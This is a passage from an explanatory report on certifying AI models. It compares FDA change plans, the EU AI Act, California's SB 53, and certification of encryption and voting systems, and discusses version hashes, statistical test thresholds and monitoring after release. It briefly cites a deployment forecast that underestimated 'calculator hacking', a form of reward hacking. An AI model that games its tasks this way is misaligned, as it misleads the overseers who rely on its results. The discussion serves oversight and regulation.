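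The FDA's 2024 guidance for AI-enabled software recommends that a plan for changes describe each change specifically, include a protocol for making and testing the changes, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the acceptance criteria and how updates reach users.

Suppose a program marks suspected strokes on brain scans. The plan might allow retraining on images from a new brand of scanner if the new version still finds at least 92% of the strokes in a held-out test set. A version that finds 91% can't be released under the plan. Neither can a version that looks for tumors, because changes under a plan have to stay within the device's intended use.

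The fixed threshold limits the total loss across updates. If the plan only required each version to be at most one point worse than the last, ten updates could lose ten points. Under a related safeguard in the statute, manufacturers who seek clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA originally authorized, not one changed later under a plan.

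The customer-service company could write a similar plan for monthly retraining, requiring each new version to complete 3,000 fresh conversations without a disclosure. As with the developer's 20 candidates, repeated testing would give an unsafe version more chances to pass. If all twelve updates in a year had a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one passed would be 46%. To keep that yearly chance at about 5%, the company would need roughly 5,500 conversations per update. A plan reduces the number of applications to the regulator, but it requires more testing than a single certificate with the same protection.

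### The EU AI Act and California's SB 53

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products, such as machinery, and systems used in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit scoring. The customer-service assistant would probably not be high-risk, but a system in which the company used the same weights to rank job applicants would be.

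Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. In most of the listed areas, Article 43 lets providers do the assessment themselves, so no outside body issues a certificate. Some biometric systems and many regulated products need an independent assessor, called a notified body. Under Article 44, its certificates last at most four years for systems in the listed areas and five for those in regulated products. The provider can renew them after a reassessment, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw them if the system no longer complies.

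A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications, which is similar to the FDA's approach.

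The Act requires the technical documentation to give the system's version, the versions of relevant software, and the hardware it is meant to run on. The declaration of conformity gives the system's name, type and any further "unambiguous reference" that makes it traceable. A provider could use the hash H as that reference but doesn't have to, because the Act does not identify a system by its weights. A system can therefore remain the same in law after retraining if the provider planned the change, and it can need a new assessment even with unchanged weights if the provider gives it a new purpose.

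These rules are still untested. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed areas and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including documentation and, for the most capable models, evaluation and incident reporting, but these duties don't involve a conformity certificate.

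California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to disclose information about them but does not require the models to be approved. Frontier models are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a report on matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

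SB 53 sets no numerical threshold for "substantially modified". Large developers have to explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The law explicitly requires them to publish a justification for material changes to the framework, not for changes to a model, although Ristea and Mavroudis summarize it as requiring developers to disclose and justify substantial modifications.

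Regulators can have trouble with a system whose versions nobody can trace. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualized images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States took action. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that it remains unclear which model version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

| | Encryption modules | US voting systems | Medical software with a change plan | EU high-risk AI |
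|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Listed module version | Listed configuration with file hashes | Authorized version plus described changes | System with a stated purpose and version |
| Environment | Tested platforms; compatible ones without NIST's assurance | Listed hardware and software | Conditions of use in the authorization | Intended use, with documented hardware and software |
| Tests | Security requirements and known answers | Voting guidelines, including a source code review | Safety and effectiveness; set criteria for each change | Legal requirements, often self-assessed |
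| What ends or voids approval | Changes outside the rules, or revocation; expiry limits new use | Unauthorized modification or decertification | Significant changes outside the plan need new authorization | Substantial modification, expiry or withdrawal |
| Later checks | New tests for updates and renewals | Malfunction reports and field reviews by permission | Manufacturer's monitoring, incident reports and FDA inspections | Provider's monitoring and market authorities |

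### Which conditions a language model lacks

Certifying a fixed version works best for encryption, because the specification gives exactly one correct output for each input and reviewers can read the code to check that it follows the published algorithm. Laboratories can test only a tiny fraction of the inputs to a common algorithm like AES-256, which encrypts 128-bit blocks with 256-bit keys and so has 2³⁸⁴ combinations of block and key. But the code review rules out something like the function G, which passes the listed tests and fails everywhere else. Voting systems have similar advantages, since reviewers can read the source code and officials know how many votes a stack of test ballots contains.

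A general language model clearly meets one condition, because anyone who has its files can fix the version with a hash. The operator can also list the engine, chips and settings, although keeping to that list has the drawbacks described earlier. But the inputs aren't limited the way a ballot scanner's are, because a chat window accepts any text. The specification is also much less exact. A requirement such as "does not disclose customer data" has no table of correct replies, so someone has to judge each reply. A reviewer also can't read billions of weights as a procedure and check that it protects privacy.

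These differences also make changes harder to classify. NIST's 30% rule and the EAC's definition of a minor change both depend on a product having separate parts. Retraining can alter most of a model's weights slightly, and nobody can reliably list the behaviors that changed. A cautious certifier would have to treat every retrained model as a new version. This is much less of a problem for a narrow product such as the form with 125,000 possible inputs, because a tester can recheck every reply after each change.

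Encryption modules run self-tests and block their data output if a test fails, and model operators could easily do something similar. An operator with a deterministic engine could replay 50 of the certified conversations whenever a server starts, and refuse to serve customers if any reply differs. This would often catch a new repetition penalty or weights compressed during loading.

### Certifying the developer as well as the version

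The practical reason to certify a process is speed. One voting system listed by the EAC took more than ten months to certify, from the manufacturer's application for testing in August 2025 to certification in June 2026. The ChatGPT conversations that Williams and colleagues studied came from four deployments in about eight months. An AI model might be out of date before a comparable review was finished.

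A process certificate covers how a developer trains, tests, approves and withdraws its models, so it can stay in force when the weights change. Existing schemes include parts of this. The EAC requires manufacturers to have written policies for quality and change control. If a system is sent back during testing because of serious defects, the manufacturer has to work out why its own checks missed them. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and a notified body that certifies the quality management system also audits it periodically.

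Good procedures can still produce a bad version. OpenAI's deployment simulation was a careful process, yet its forecast for calculator hacking was about 21 times too low. A process certificate also gives a buyer no failure rate for the model now in service. NTIA reports concerns that compulsory certification would favor established companies, and one commenter it quotes warned of delays even in correcting errors in products already on the market.

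Monitoring after release avoids some weaknesses of both approaches because it uses real conversations in the real environment. Suppose an auditor reads a random 3,000 of the company's million daily conversations each day. If the auditor finds no disclosures in a month, and neither the system nor the traffic has changed, the 95% limit on the failure rate falls to about 0.003%, or 33 disclosures a day. The limit from the pre-release tests was 1,000 a day.

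But monitoring finds failures after they have harmed someone. The auditor reads 0.3% of the conversations, so on average about 333 disclosures will occur for each one in the sample, whether that takes a few hours or several months. A test before release is therefore still needed, and the version and the monitoring should be certified together. NTIA similarly argues that responsibility for proving claims about a system should continue throughout its life.

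The certificate also has to state what happens when the auditor finds a disclosure. The EAC's procedure for decertifying a voting system starts with an informal inquiry, then moves to a formal investigation and a chance for the manufacturer to fix the problem. The manufacturer then has 20 business days to appeal. The customer-service model would handle about 28 million conversations in the appeal period alone, so its certificate would need a rule, agreed in advance, for switching the model off or restoring the previous version the same day.
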